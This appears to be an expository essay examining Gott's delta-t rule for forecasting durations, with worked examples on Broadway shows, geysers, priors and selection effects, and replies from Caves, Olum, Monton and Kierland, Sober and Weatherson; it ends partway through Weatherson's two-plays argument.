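The 95 per cent range does fairly well in every group, and a sample of a few dozen shows would be too small to reliably distinguish these scores from 95 per cent. The even-chance forecast fails badly. Among 44 such shows, about ten of the 11 youngest would double their age and only one or two of the 11 oldest would, while the rule predicts five or six in each group. Gott collected the opening and closing dates needed to make this comparison for the real shows, but he published only the overall scores.

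Sober proposes a check of this kind for two of Gott's best-known successes. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, so the rule gave it one chance in 40 of lasting more than another 1,950 years. Sober asks whether one in 40 repressive regimes of that age lasts that long, and whether one in 40 eight-year-old barriers like the Berlin Wall stands for more than another 312 years. He bets that the true frequencies are far lower, but he does not count any cases.

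Gott's rule implies that an old species will probably outlast a young one. Sober cites data from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found in 1973 that, within various groups of organisms, the chance that a genus or family would die out did not depend on how long it had existed. Sober acknowledges that genera and families are larger units than species, but the finding counts against assuming that older species are more likely to survive.

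The evidence on leaders supports Gott's rule better. Gott cites *Of Time and Power* (1991), a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already in power predicted future time in power better than any other variable they examined. Ord explains how this pattern can arise even if nobody grows more secure in office. If leaders face different risks of losing power, those at high risk fall early, and those who remain are mostly the ones who were secure all along. The same would happen on Broadway if flops close first. The rule may therefore do better on real leaders and shows than in the constant-rate model. However, this pattern does not establish that leaders have an even chance of doubling their time in office no matter how long they have already served. For example, Queen Elizabeth II had reigned for 41 years in 1993, so under the rule she had an even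 chance of still being on the throne at 108.

### Competing with a forecaster who has records

Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the leaders test began. Gott compared the rule's 95 per cent range for Clinton's remaining time in office with two other ranges, one based only on the lengths of earlier presidencies and one that combined the constitutional rules, including the two-term limit, with past rates of death, resignation, impeachment and re-election.

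| Method | 95% range for further days in office | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 3 to 4,953 | 1,521 |
| Past presidencies | 72 to 4,295 | 60 |
| Constitutional rules and past rates | 226 to 2,796 | 12 |

Clinton left office 2,795 days later, so all three ranges were right. Gott compares his rule to a crude X-ray telescope, which locates a source within a large box. A better telescope may later locate the source within a smaller box, but that does not make the first reading wrong.

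The comparison is fair to the 95 per cent ranges, but the rule also gives probabilities for outcomes within its range. It gave Clinton an even chance of being out of office by 1 October 1993, and only a 9 per cent chance of completing his first term, which most presidents do. All three methods get the same score on a test that counts only whether the outcome fell inside the 95 per cent range. A better test would score each method by how much probability it gave to what happened, over many leaders, because one president could favour any method by luck.

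Gott wants the successes to support forecasts in cases where no such rival exists, above all for the human species. In his model of mammal extinction, which has a constant extinction rate and a mean lifetime of 2 million years, a species aged 200,000 years is in the same position as a one-year-old show in the Broadway model. The 95 per cent range would be right for 98 per cent of such species. But 90 per cent of them would double their age, while the rule gives each a 50 per cent chance of doing so.

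## Geysers of unknown lifespan: the prior that the rule assumes

Gott recommends his rule for things with no record of how long others of their kind have lasted. Monton and Kierland invented a case that fits this condition. You arrive at Geyser Intergalactic Park knowing only that a geyser starts shooting liquid at some time and stops at some later time. You find an active geyser, and the sign beside it shows that it started 10 minutes ago. The sign beside a second geyser shows that it started years ago.

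Without the signs, you would have made the same guess about both. With them, it would not surprise you if the younger geyser stopped while you watched, but you would feel very lucky to see the end of the older one. Monton and Kierland conclude that you should expect the older geyser to keep erupting for longer. They call this change of expectations a "Gott-like shift" and defend it more firmly than Gott's exact probabilities.

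The intuition that an old geyser will keep running may come partly from guessing at causes. A geyser that has run for years probably has a durable cause, which will probably keep it running. Monton and Kierland notice that Gott's own examples encourage this kind of reasoning. He points out that five of the Seven Wonders of the ancient world were still standing at the time of the list, and that only the pyramids, by far the oldest, stand today. He also advises travellers against taking ships that have not completed a good number of voyages. But his rule uses only a thing's age, not an explanation of why it has lasted.

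Monton and Kierland take Sober to hold that nobody should forecast without data, so he would refuse to do so at the park. They object that he would then be no more surprised to see a geyser stop after millions of years than after a few seconds. They imagine him replying that, for all the visitor knows, almost every geyser lasts slightly longer than the old one has, and most of them started at about the same time, so endings like this are now common. They answer that there are many other possibilities in which the old geyser's end would be surprising, and that it seems more likely that one of those is true. They are already using a prior when they judge some possibilities more likely than others, so the visitor needs a prior that suits someone who knows nothing about geysers.

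### Buch's derivation

The 1993 version of the delta-t argument did not mention a prior. In 1994 *Nature* published letters from critics and a reply from Gott. Caves explains that one of the critics, P. Buch, had found a gap in the argument. The argument starts from the probability of a present age when the total duration is known. For example, if a geyser runs for 40 minutes, a visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point during that time. The argument ends with the probability of a total duration when the present age is known. Getting from the first probability to the second requires Bayes's theorem, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, which needs a prior. Buch worked out which prior would produce Gott's numbers.

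The prior gives each total duration *T* a weight proportional to 1/*T*, so every tenfold range of durations gets the same weight. Under this prior, a geyser is as likely to last between 1 and 10 minutes as between 10 and 100 minutes, or between 1,000 and 10,000 years. Statisticians call it the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys, who recommended it for any positive quantity that has no upper limit and about which nothing is known.

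The evidence is the present age *t*. If the visitor's arrival falls at random within the geyser's run, the chance of finding it at any particular age is proportional to 1/*T*, provided that *T* is longer than *t*. A 20-minute geyser is twice as likely as a 40-minute one to be in its tenth minute when the visitor turns up. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/*T*² for durations longer than *t*, and zero for shorter ones. The area under 1/*T*² from *t* to infinity is 1/*t*, so multiplying by *t* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the posterior is *t*/*T*². The chance that the total duration is at least (1 + *Y*) times the present age is then

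*t* × 1/((1 + *Y*)*t*) = 1/(1 + *Y*),

which is Gott's rule. For the 10-minute geyser the posterior is 10/*T*². The 95 per cent range for its total duration runs from 10¼ minutes to 400 minutes, and the area between those limits is 0.975 − 0.025 = 0.95.

Buch concluded from this that the rule was unreasonable, because the weights in a 1/*T* prior add up to infinity and so cannot be scaled to sum to 1. Gott accepted the derivation but not the conclusion. He replied that the prior is harmless, because the posterior does add up to 1, and that 1/*T* is the appropriate "vague Bayesian prior" for someone who does not know even roughly how long the thing will last. Caves, who disagrees with Gott on most other points, thinks Gott was right about this.

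### Why 1/*T*?

In another letter in the exchange, *Future prospects discussed*, Goodman (1994) objected to turning ignorance into probabilities at all. Goodman took Gott to be relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one. Someone who knows nothing about a duration also knows nothing about its square, but applying the principle to each gives different answers. If we know only that something lasts less than 100 years and treat all durations as equally likely, it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting less than 50 years. If we instead treat all values of the duration squared as equally likely, the chance is 25 per cent, because 50 squared is a quarter of 100 squared. Gott replied that some versions of the principle are sound and that the Copernican principle is one of them.

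The 1/*T* prior passes Goodman's test, because if every tenfold range of *T* has the same weight, so does every tenfold range of *T*² or any other power of *T*. This property is useful, but it doesn't explain why someone who knows nothing about *T* should start from 1/*T*. Monton and Kierland searched Gott's papers for a reason and found that he pointed to other people's use of the prior, said that speculation alone was unlikely to produce a "smarter" one, and argued that it agrees with the Copernican principle. The last point would persuade someone who already accepts that principle, but it is circular as independent support for the delta-t argument.

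They find a better reason in the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the prior from two requirements. The first is that the forecast should not depend on when you arrive, so a geyser that has been running for 10 minutes gets the same forecast on a Monday as on a Tuesday. The second is scale invariance. Suppose you misread the sign, and the geyser has been running for 10 years, not 10 minutes. Your forecast is scale invariant if you would only change "minutes" to "years" and keep the same numbers.

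Scale invariance means that someone with no idea of the timescale should use the same prior function whatever the unit of time. Let *w*(*T*) be the weight that this prior gives to a duration of *T* minutes. In a new unit, the same duration is α*T* (for seconds, α is 60). The new unit spreads the same probability over α times as many units, so the weight at α*T* in the new unit is *w*(*T*)/α. Since the function must be the same in both units, *w*(α*T*) = *w*(*T*)/α for every α, and only multiples of 1/*T* satisfy this.

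Monton and Kierland regard this as the strongest argument for the prior, and it fits the park visitor's situation well. It leaves open whether the prior describes the durations of all geysers or only of those running when the visitor arrives.

### The chance of finding a geyser running

As Caves showed with the dogs, you are twice as likely to meet an animal that lives twice as long. The physicist Ken Olum makes the same objection to Buch's derivation in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002). If the prior *w*(*T*) describes all the geysers that will ever exist, the durations of those running at any moment are distributed in proportion to *T* × *w*(*T*). Olum calls the extra *T* the "anthropic factor", a name from Buch's letter.

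The factor *T* cancels the 1/*T* in the likelihood. The posterior is then proportional to *w*(*T*) for durations longer than the present age, so the visitor learns from the sign only that the geyser's total duration is more than 10 minutes. The prior 1/*T* no longer gives Gott's rule or any other forecast, because its weights beyond the present age add up to infinity, and the durations below any finite limit have a zero share of that total. Gott's rule now follows from the prior 1/*T*² instead.

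| Prior for all geysers | Chance of doubling in age, without the factor *T* | Chance of doubling in age, with the factor *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*T* | 50% | no forecast |
| 1/*T*² | 25% | 50% |

Caves checks the result without using the Copernican principle. A park ranger who sees the geyser start and is still there 10 minutes later has learned only that it lasts more than 10 minutes. A visitor who arrives at that moment and reads the sign knows the same about the geyser, yet Buch's derivation, starting from the same prior, gives the visitor a different forecast. Caves concludes that the derivation is wrong.

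Caves argues that the mistake is to assume that a random moment falls within the thing's lifetime, when most fall before it begins or after it ends. If a geyser runs for an hour on average and could have started at any time in a given year, a visitor has about one chance in 8,760 of finding it running. Finding it running is therefore evidence for a long run, and Buch's derivation leaves that evidence out.

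Olum tests the factor on radioactive decay, where physicists know the prior. Without the factor, the posterior for a nucleus that has already lasted some time leans too far towards early decay. For a nucleus with an average life of 20 minutes that has survived the first 15, leaving out the factor gives a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting another hour. Including it gives the correct figure of 5 per cent.

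Olum also checked whether real durations follow either prior. He took the Broadway shows in an online database that opened between June 1970 and May 1990 and grouped them by length of run, with each group covering runs about twice as long as the last. The 1/*T* prior would put the same number of shows in every group, but the numbers peak at runs of 50 to 100 days and then fall steeply. Beyond the peak, apart from a few very long runs, the distribution is close to 1/*T* to the power 1.7. This is close enough to 1/*T*² to help explain why Gott did well with Broadway's older shows. With the factor included, an exponent of 1.7 gives a show past the peak a 62 per cent chance of doubling its age, compared with 50 per cent under Gott's rule.

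The rule does worse with new shows. It gives a show that has run for four days a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within another 156 days, but 78 per cent of such shows in Olum's data closed in that time. Few of Gott's 44 shows were that young in May 1993, so this error could have affected few of his predictions.

### Monton and Kierland's replies

Monton and Kierland answer Caves and Olum in three ways. Their most important reply is that the prior need not describe all geysers, and Gott does not say that it does. They suggest reading it as the visitor's expectations about geysers now running, which already include the factor *T*, so the visitor should not multiply by it again. Since the visitor is comparing two running geysers, it seems natural to them to apply scale invariance to this prior.

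Both sides agree that a prior of 1/*T* for running geysers is equivalent to a prior of 1/*T*² for all geysers. Caves even has his own invariance argument for 1/*T*², the only prior that leaves the joint probabilities of past and future durations unchanged when both durations are multiplied by the same number. So both sides recommend the same forecast to a visitor who has no idea of the timescale.

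They differ over where the forecast comes from. Monton and Kierland derive it from a particular way of treating the visitor's ignorance, and they admit that rationality does not require that treatment. Someone who instead applies scale invariance to all geysers assumes no more knowledge, but ends up with the "no forecast" entry in the table. Ignorance alone therefore does not lead to Gott's rule, because the visitor also has to choose how to represent that ignorance.

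Monton and Kierland also question the factor *T*, which assumes that geysers start at an even rate through time. A visitor might know otherwise. If every geyser that will ever exist is running today, you learn nothing about how long a geyser lasts from finding it in progress. The factor then disappears, so a 1/*T* prior for all geysers gives Gott's rule. They call this case extreme. A more realistic one would have some other factor in place of *T*. For example, if the chance of finding a geyser running rose only with the square root of its duration, a 1/*T* prior would give a 71 per cent chance that the geyser will double its present age.

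Their remaining reply concerns the 1/*T* in the likelihood, which rests on the assumption that a visitor is equally likely to come across a geyser at any stage of its run. If some stages are easier to come across than others, the likelihood changes, the cancellation fails, and the visitor can again learn something from the geyser's present age, though not necessarily what Gott's rule predicts. Suppose that rangers keep each geyser closed to the public for the first half of its run. A visitor who sees a geyser 10 minutes into its run can then be sure that it will stop within 10 more.

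Monton and Kierland find it ironic that critics fault Gott for choosing a prior without evidence, and then refute him with assumptions about starting times that also lack evidence. This charge is less damaging to Caves than it looks, because he assumes evenly distributed starting times as his interpretation of Gott's temporal Copernican principle, and he does not claim that the principle is always true. Anyone who drops the assumption to avoid the factor *T* also gives up the idea that nothing is special about the moment of observation.

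### When the factor drops out

Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument* that Gott's method needs no such factor provided that the period from which your moment of observation is drawn expands and contracts with the lifetime of the thing, so that you could not have looked too early or too late. The Berlin Wall does not meet this condition. Gott could have taken his holiday in 1959 and found no wall, and a student on a similar trip in 1999 would have found only remnants.

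The human species seems to pass this test, because no human can look for humanity before it exists or after it has gone. Olum gives a different reason for the same factor in this case. He argues that a species that lasts longer contains more people, so you were more likely to exist at all if humanity is long-lived. Bostrom calls this premise the self-indication assumption and rejects it.

Olum explains the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom give heads an even chance before you see your room number. Your low number is a hundred times likelier on heads than on tails, so they then put the chance of heads at 99 per cent. Olum also counts the fact that you exist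 as evidence. That is a hundred times likelier on tails, so the two effects cancel and the chance of heads remains even.

Olum then describes two experiments on which he expects everyone to agree. In one, the experimenter tosses the coin and, depending on the result, draws ten or a thousand people at random from a very large pool that includes you. If you find yourself in a low-numbered room, the chance of heads is 50 per cent. In the other, the experimenter has promised to include you whichever way the coin lands, and the chance of heads, given a low-numbered room, is 99 per cent. Applying this to the human species requires deciding which experiment resembles being born. Olum thinks it is the random draw, because nobody promised you a place, and at most a few of the people in the rooms could have had such a promise.

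The factor *T* returns even for humanity if Olum is right, but not if Bostrom is. Bostrom still rejects Gott's forecast for the species, because Gott's method leaves out the forecaster's own prior and Bostrom thinks we have plenty of information about what might end the human race. Olum adds that a sensible prior would have two peaks, because we may well destroy ourselves soon, now that we have the means and lack good safeguards, but could last for a very long time if we avoid that and settle the galaxy. A prior that falls smoothly, as both 1/*T* and 1/*T*² do, cannot represent this view.

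### Weights that add up to infinity

Both priors are improper. With 1/*T*, every tenfold range of durations has the same weight, so the total weight is infinite towards both very short and very long durations. With 1/*T*², each tenfold range has a tenth of the weight of the one below it, so the total is finite for long durations and infinite only for durations close to zero.

The 1/*T*² prior therefore has an easy repair: it adds up to a finite number if we suppose that nothing of the kind in question lasts less than a day. For anything more than a day old, it still gives exactly Gott's rule. But because it puts nearly all the probability on short lifespans, a wall built today would have one chance in 365 of lasting more than a year, a forecast nobody would have made for the Berlin Wall in 1961.

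Olum tests the 1/*T* prior the same way, by asking what chance you would have given the Wall, when it was new, of lasting between one year and 100,000 years. Under the prior this chance is zero, because that range has finite weight and the total weight is infinite. Gott suggested cutting the prior off at a tiny duration and a huge one, and mentioned 10^5,000,000 years as an upper limit. Olum calculates that the chance is then one in a million, since the range spans five of about five million factors of ten. Anyone who would have put the chance higher did not hold this prior.

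Monton and Kierland are not worried that the prior is improper. They point out that the posterior adds up to 1, and that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi devised a system of probability in which every opinion is conditional on some evidence, so the visitor need not have an opinion about a geyser before reading its sign. They acknowledge that other philosophers, including Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, reject improper priors. Rényi's system removes the inconsistency and may describe the park visitor quite well, but it does not describe Gott in Berlin, because he could have been asked in 1961 how long the new wall would last and would presumably have had some idea.

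Half of the posterior probability lies below twice the present age, but the other half extends so far that the mean total duration is infinite. This also affects Caves's analysis. In his 2000 paper, he calculates the chance of finding a thing in progress as its average duration divided by the length of the period in which it might have started, and he assumes that this average is finite. That requires a prior that falls faster than 1/*T*². The only prior that yields Gott's rule narrowly fails this condition.

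Putting an upper limit, or cap, on the total duration solves both problems, at the price of changing the forecast. If nothing lasts longer than *M*, the chance that a thing of age *t* doubles its age falls from ½ to

(½ − *t*/*M*)/(1 − *t*/*M*).

If the rule's prior is capped at a total lifespan of 1,000 years, the chance that something 100 years old lasts at least another 100 years is 0.4 divided by 0.9, or 44 per cent.

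| Longest possible total duration | Chance that a 100-year-old thing reaches 200 | Chance that it reaches 1,000 | Average further duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 44% | 0% | 156 years |
| 10,000 years | 49.5% | 9.1% | 365 years |
| 1 million years | 50% | 10% | 821 years |
| No limit | 50% | 10% | infinite |

The chance of doubling hardly depends on the cap unless the cap is within a few multiples of the present age, so the visitor to the park needs only a rough idea of the longest possible duration. The average duration is much more sensitive. A forecaster who needs it, for instance to decide how much to spend on maintaining something, will get an answer determined largely by the choice of cap. A given cap also matters more as things get older. With a cap of 1,000 years, the chance of doubling is 29 per cent for something aged 300 and zero for something aged 500.

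Monton and Kierland think most people's real priors have a cap on duration. For example, the Sun's finite lifetime arguably limits every process on Earth. Real priors are therefore usually proper, and Gott's rule approximates them. The cap also means that scale invariance fails for very long durations. You may be happy to replace minutes with years in a forecast about a geyser, but not with billions of years.

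### Things that might never end

A cap on lifespan rules out the possibility that a thing lasts for ever, and Gott's rule does too, though less obviously. As *Y* grows, 1/(1 + *Y*) shrinks towards zero, so the rule gives an infinite future zero probability. Before he came to defend the rule, Monton raised this objection with Roush in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), which accused Gott of assuming without justification that the human race will not last for ever.

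An improper prior makes this hard to correct. If you think there is a 1 per cent chance that something will never end, you need to give "never" one ninety-ninth of the total weight of all the finite durations. But that total is infinite, so no finite weight is large enough. If you give "never" an infinite weight instead, it overwhelms everything else as soon as you learn the present age, because with a 1/*T*² prior the durations that remain possible have only a finite total weight.

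You could instead pick some finite weight *k*. With a 1/*T*² prior and the factor *T* included, the chance that a thing of age *t* never ends is *kt*/(1 + *kt*). This is zero for a new thing and rises with age, so no choice of *k* gives a thing a 1 per cent chance from the start. If you choose *k* so that the Wall had a 1 per cent chance of standing for ever when it was eight years old, it has a 9 per cent chance at 80 and an even chance at about 800. Fixing *k* therefore makes 800 years a special timescale, which breaks the scale invariance that was the reason for using the prior.

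Setting a minimum duration makes the calculation possible but gives a worse answer. If the prior starts at one day and includes a 1 per cent chance that a wall never falls, a wall that reaches the age of eight is 97 per cent likely to stand for ever. Under this prior, fewer than one in 2,900 of the walls that eventually fall would have lasted that long, so nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the walls that never fall. Anyone who takes seriously the possibility that a wall or the human race will last for ever needs a prior with real information about ordinary lifespans.

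### Ten more minutes at the geyser

Monton and Roush also argued that the rule's predictions are weaker than they seem, that the argument refutes itself, and that some versions of it are incompatible with Bayesian conditionalisation. Conditionalisation is the ordinary way of updating probabilities. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the probabilities of the rest increase in proportion until they add up to 1.

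Gott's rule might conflict with Bayesian updating, because a Bayesian chooses a prior once and then uses each posterior as the prior for the next piece of evidence, whereas Gott starts again from the same 1/*T* prior for every forecast. Monton and Kierland test whether this matters by having the visitor wait at the 10-minute geyser for another 10 minutes. At minute 20, applying the rule again gives a 95 per cent chance that the geyser will stop between 20/39 of a minute and 780 minutes later, or between about minute 20.5 and minute 800. The table shows the visitor's forecast at minute 10 and how ordinary updating changes it if the geyser is still running at minute 20.

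| When the geyser stops | Probability at minute 10 | Probability at minute 20, after updating |
|---|---|---|
| Before minute 20 | 50% | 0% |
| Minute 20 to 20.5 | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| Minute 20.5 to 800 | 47.5% | 95% |
| After minute 800 | 1.25% | 2.5% |

If the geyser survives to minute 20, the top row is ruled out. That row held half the probability, so the probabilities of the other three rows double. The result is the same 95 per cent that the rule gives when applied afresh at minute 20. The two methods agree for any ages. For example, at minute 10 the rule gives the geyser a 10/20 chance of reaching minute 20, and at minute 20 it gives a 20/40 chance of reaching minute 40. Multiplying these gives 10/40, the same chance of reaching minute 40 that the rule gave at minute 10.

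The agreement depends on not treating minute 20 as a second random arrival. A visitor who stays put for the extra 10 minutes learns only that the geyser did not stop. Someone who multiplied by another 1/*T* at minute 20, as if arriving again, would get a posterior proportional to 1/*T*³ and a 25 per cent chance of doubling. In Buch's derivation, then, only the first reading of the sign counts as evidence for a short run. Caves and Olum avoid this asymmetry because they take every reading, including the first, only to rule out the durations that have already passed.

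In January 2005, before he and Kierland published this demonstration, Monton added a comment to the online copy of the 2001 paper: "I now think that Gott's argument is mostly right." He limited this to cases where the forecaster has no other information. His paper with Kierland emphasizes this limit more. They call Jaynes's argument for the 1/*T* prior a beautiful result that typically does not apply in practice, because a forecaster often, "perhaps always", knows more than the thing's present age. In that case they advise choosing a different prior and updating it in the ordinary way.

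## A wedding guest: when the moment of observation is not random

A forecaster nearly always knows a thing's age and how they came to observe it. Gott recognised that the circumstances of the observation can make the forecast unreliable, and he warned against using his rule at a friend's wedding. One minute after the vows, the rule gives the marriage an even chance of ending within the next minute, and a 95 per cent chance of ending between 1.5 seconds and 39 minutes later.

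Gott's poll of all observers works only if they arrive evenly throughout a thing's existence, but wedding guests all arrive at the start. If every guest at every wedding used the rule to predict how long the marriage would last, nearly all would be wrong, because hardly any marriages end within 39 minutes.

Gott makes a similar exception for the Universe, because intelligent life appeared so late that nobody could have observed its early part. He gives little other guidance on which moments count as random, and Bostrom complains in *The Doomsday Argument* that Gott leaves this "all-important question" largely undiscussed.

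### Seeing a geyser by appointment

Gott makes an exception for the wedding guest because the guest has come to see a special moment. Monton and Kierland think this reason is too broad. In their imaginary park, a ranger hurries you to a geyser that is about to shoot purple liquid, which it does exactly once per run. You arrive in time, and a sign shows how long the geyser has been running. You too have come to see a special moment, but you have no idea whether the purple phase falls early or late in the run. They conclude that the rule works as well here as for any other geyser in the park. It fails at the wedding because a wedding always comes at the start of a marriage.

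They explain the failure with the example of a tour bus. Suppose you know that all geysers run either for one hour or for a number of years, but not which. Say the longer time is ten years and the two possibilities are equally likely. The bus takes you to see a geyser start and leaves after ten minutes. You would have seen it run for those ten minutes in either case, so they are no evidence for either possibility, and the odds stay even. This is a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because the way you came to observe something favours certain ages or durations.

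Now suppose the bus happens to pass a geyser in the tenth minute of its run. The chance that a running geyser is in that minute is one in 60 if geysers run for an hour, and about one in 5.3 million if they run for ten years. Monton and Kierland therefore count the sighting as evidence for the shorter run, and with these figures the evidence is very strong.

The third row of the table adds the possibility that a passenger passes a geyser when it is quiet. Suppose the geyser erupts once, starting at an unknown time in a given century. The chance that the bus passes during the tenth minute of the eruption is then one in about 53 million, for any eruption that lasts at least ten minutes.

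| How you come to see the tenth minute | Chance if geysers run one hour | Chance if geysers run ten years | Odds afterwards, one hour to ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus brings you to see the start | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The bus passes a geyser that was certain to be running | 1 in 60 | 1 in 5.3 million | about 88,000 to 1 |
| The bus passes a geyser that might have been quiet | 1 in 53 million | 1 in 53 million | 1 to 1 |

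The last row shows the cancellation that Caves and Olum found, so passing by chance shifts the odds only if the passenger was bound to find a geyser running. Caves treats every forecast from a known age as if the observer had come by appointment, so in his view the wedding guest and the passer-by should make the same forecast, just as the park ranger and the visitor should.

Gott, and Monton and Kierland, need the exception for observations that are not random, because they take a chance sighting to be evidence in itself. Someone who started from the 1/*T* prior and then observed the thing at a prearranged time could not make a forecast, because the weights on the remaining possible durations would add up to infinity.

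### A stranger finds a newlywed couple

A stranger who happens to walk past a church and meets a couple one minute after their vows was not invited, so there is no selection effect. Gott's rule would still give an absurd prediction. Monton and Kierland explain that the stranger knows roughly how long marriages last. Almost no one expects a marriage to end within a minute, so learning that this one has lasted a minute barely changes the stranger's estimate.

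Caves describes a similar case in which you look for a book-club meeting, knock at the wrong house and interrupt a woman's 50th birthday party. Gott's rule gives her a 1 in 2 chance of living past 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150. Although you came across her by accident, these odds are too high given what you know about how long people live.

Fixing one of these two faults does not fix the other. Gott wrote in 2007 that the rule does apply to a marriage if the date of the forecast is unrelated to the marriage. His example was Prince Charles and Princess Diana, who had been married for 11.8 years when his *Nature* paper appeared. Under the rule, the marriage would last another 3.6 months to 460 years, and the couple divorced 3.26 years later. The publication date was unrelated to their marriage. But no marriage lasts 460 years, and Britain's prime minister had announced the couple's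 separation in December 1992, so a newspaper reader had far better evidence than the marriage's age. Gott also chose this example in 2007, when he already knew how the marriage had ended.

A marriage's age can still help predict how long it will last. Monton and Kierland would expect a couple who have been married for years to stay together longer than a couple who have been married for weeks. That expectation comes from what people know about marriages, and Gott's numerical predictions don't follow from it.

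### Sober's objection

Gott lets forecasters assume that they are observing something at a random moment in its lifetime unless, as at the wedding, they have evidence against it. Sober rejects this default, arguing that whether a moment of observation is like a random draw from a thing's lifetime is a factual question, and that having no evidence against an assumption is no reason to accept it. He therefore advises forecasters to get data.

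Sober also asks what process could do the random sampling. Leslie, defending his doomsday argument, says an urn can be a useful model even when nobody draws from one. If an arrow hits you on a small island, you may ask whether it was bad luck or someone aimed at you, and it helps to imagine every square foot of the island as a slip of paper in an urn. Sober accepts this example because there is an archer, who either shoots at random or doesn't. But he denies that anything assigns people at random to moments in the history of the human race, writing that "there is no such mechanism".

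Sober points out that a thing's expected future duration could rise with its age, fall with it, or be unrelated to it, and he finds real cases of the last two. Older animals of one species usually have less time left, while in Van Valen's fossil groups, age made no difference to the chance of extinction. To illustrate all three possibilities, Sober imagines a species of bear that must grow longer fur as its climate cools. If the bears evolve faster than the climate changes, their chances of survival may improve with time. If they evolve more slowly, their chances get worse, and if they keep pace, their chances stay the same. Gott's rule assumes that expected future duration rises with age. In a note, Sober adds that scientists who don't know how two quantities are related often start by supposing that they are unrelated. A forecaster who did that would ignore age, so there is at least one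 reasonable alternative to Gott's default.

The best test of whether the moment of observation is random appears in another of Sober's notes. An anonymous referee took the 38 of Gott's 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that had closed by the start of 2002 and worked out how far through its run each had been on 27 May 1993. If the date was random, about the same number of shows should have been in each quarter of their runs.

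| Stage of the run on 27 May 1993 | Shows | Expected if the date was random |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 9 | 9.5 |
| Second quarter | 11 | 9.5 |
| Third quarter | 7 | 9.5 |
| Last quarter | 11 | 9.5 |

That is as even a spread as anyone could expect from 38 shows, and it supports Gott. (It leaves out the six shows still running, one of which, *The Phantom of the Opera*, belongs in the first quarter.) Sober suggests that the longer a Broadway show has run, the longer it may continue to run. The count can't establish that, because Caves's algebra gives an even spread for any steady supply of shows, whether or not old ones are durable. The larger problem is that the test needs the closing dates, so nobody can check that a moment was typical until the forecast is no longer needed.

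### Would nothing surprise an agnostic?

Monton and Kierland reply to this advice that a forecaster without data would be no more surprised when an ancient geyser stopped than when a new one did. They concede that such agnosticism is neither irrational nor incoherent, but they object that hardly anyone could maintain it.

The example is persuasive, but part of the surprise comes from assuming that the visitor arrives at random, which is the premise in dispute. A visitor who turns up at random during an eruption of ten million years has about one chance in a trillion of seeing its last five minutes. If you had been brought there by a guide who could tell when geysers were about to fail, you would not be surprised to see the ancient one stop. So the reply works only for someone who already believes that they arrived by chance.

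Sober could accept that belief without giving up his principle, since visitors to the park have evidence for it. They know that they were wandering about and that nobody had told them when to come. But they lack evidence about how long geysers last, and Monton and Kierland think this is where the real disagreement lies. Gott has one piece of data, the present age, and in their view Sober wants the prior to be justified by evidence.

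### How often the moment is random

Forecasters can often know that nothing about an object determined when they saw it. Gott could be confident of this in Berlin, because the timing of his holiday depended on his studies and not on the Wall. The same is true of his 1977 visit to the Soviet Union, which Glanz reports. He counted the country as 55 years old and predicted that it would last another 17 months to 2,145 years, and it fell 14 years later.

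They can much less often know that nothing about the object made them ask. Glanz describes the age in Gott's rule as the time from a thing's beginning until the moment you wonder how long it will last. But people tend to wonder at particular times, about a marriage at the wedding or when it is in trouble, about a government when it looks weak, and about a new technology when progress is quick. Gott avoided this problem in his tests on Broadway and on world leaders by fixing the date in advance. He also fixed the date when he invited *New Scientist* readers to forecast their relationship from the day the magazine arrived, but the readers most likely to accept may be those who already have doubts.

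Suppose interest in a thing is greatest at its start and falls steadily to nothing at its end. Three quarters of the people who ask how long it will last will do so in the first half of its life, so 75 per cent will see it double its age, compared with the 50 per cent that Gott's rule predicts. If interest instead rises steadily from nothing to a peak at the end, only 25 per cent will. In both cases Gott's 95 per cent range is still right for exactly 95 per cent of those who ask, because the range fails more often at one end and less often at the other by the same amount. A forecaster who needs only that range can therefore tolerate quite uneven interest, though not the wedding guest's extreme case.

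Nobody chose when to be born, so travel plans or a publication date can't settle whether we are observing the human species at a random moment. Gott's forecast treats every year of the species' existence as an equally likely time to be alive, but his 1997 article contains a reason to doubt this. Answering the objection that we live in an exceptional age of discovery, he wrote that people are likely to find themselves in a century with a large population, because most people are born in such centuries. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that a random observer is equally likely to be at any time in a civilisation's history only if the number of observers stays the same throughout, an assumption that is "unreasonable in most cases". It doesn't hold for humans, because our population has grown enormously.

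## Two plays running at once: choosing what to count, from when and in what units

A forecaster who observes at a random moment still has to choose what to measure. Someone who sees two plays in New York can ask how long each will run, or how long both will keep running at the same time, and the answers depend on different starting dates. The philosopher Brian Weatherson used this choice in *Against the Copernicans* (2007) to argue that Gott's rule leads to absurd results.

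### Weatherson's argument

Suppose play A has been running for *x* weeks and play B, which opened later, for *y* weeks. Weatherson considers three facts: A is running, B is running, and both are running. Both plays have been running together only since B opened, so the third fact, like the second, is *y* weeks old. The table applies Gott's rule to each fact, with an example that forecasts 10 weeks ahead when A is 30 weeks old and B is 10 weeks old.

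| Fact | Present age | Chance that it still holds after *z* more weeks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is running | *x* | *x*/(*x* + *z*) | 75% |
| B is running | *y* | *y*/(*y* + *z*) | 50% |
| A and B are both running | *y* | *y*/(*y* + *z*) | 50% |

To find how likely A is to be running if B is running, divide the chance that both are by the chance that B is:

P(A running | B running) = [*y*/(*y* + *z*)] ÷ [*y*/(*y* + *z*)] = 1.

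So anyone who applies the rule to all three facts must be certain that A will not close before B, even though they know only when the two plays opened.

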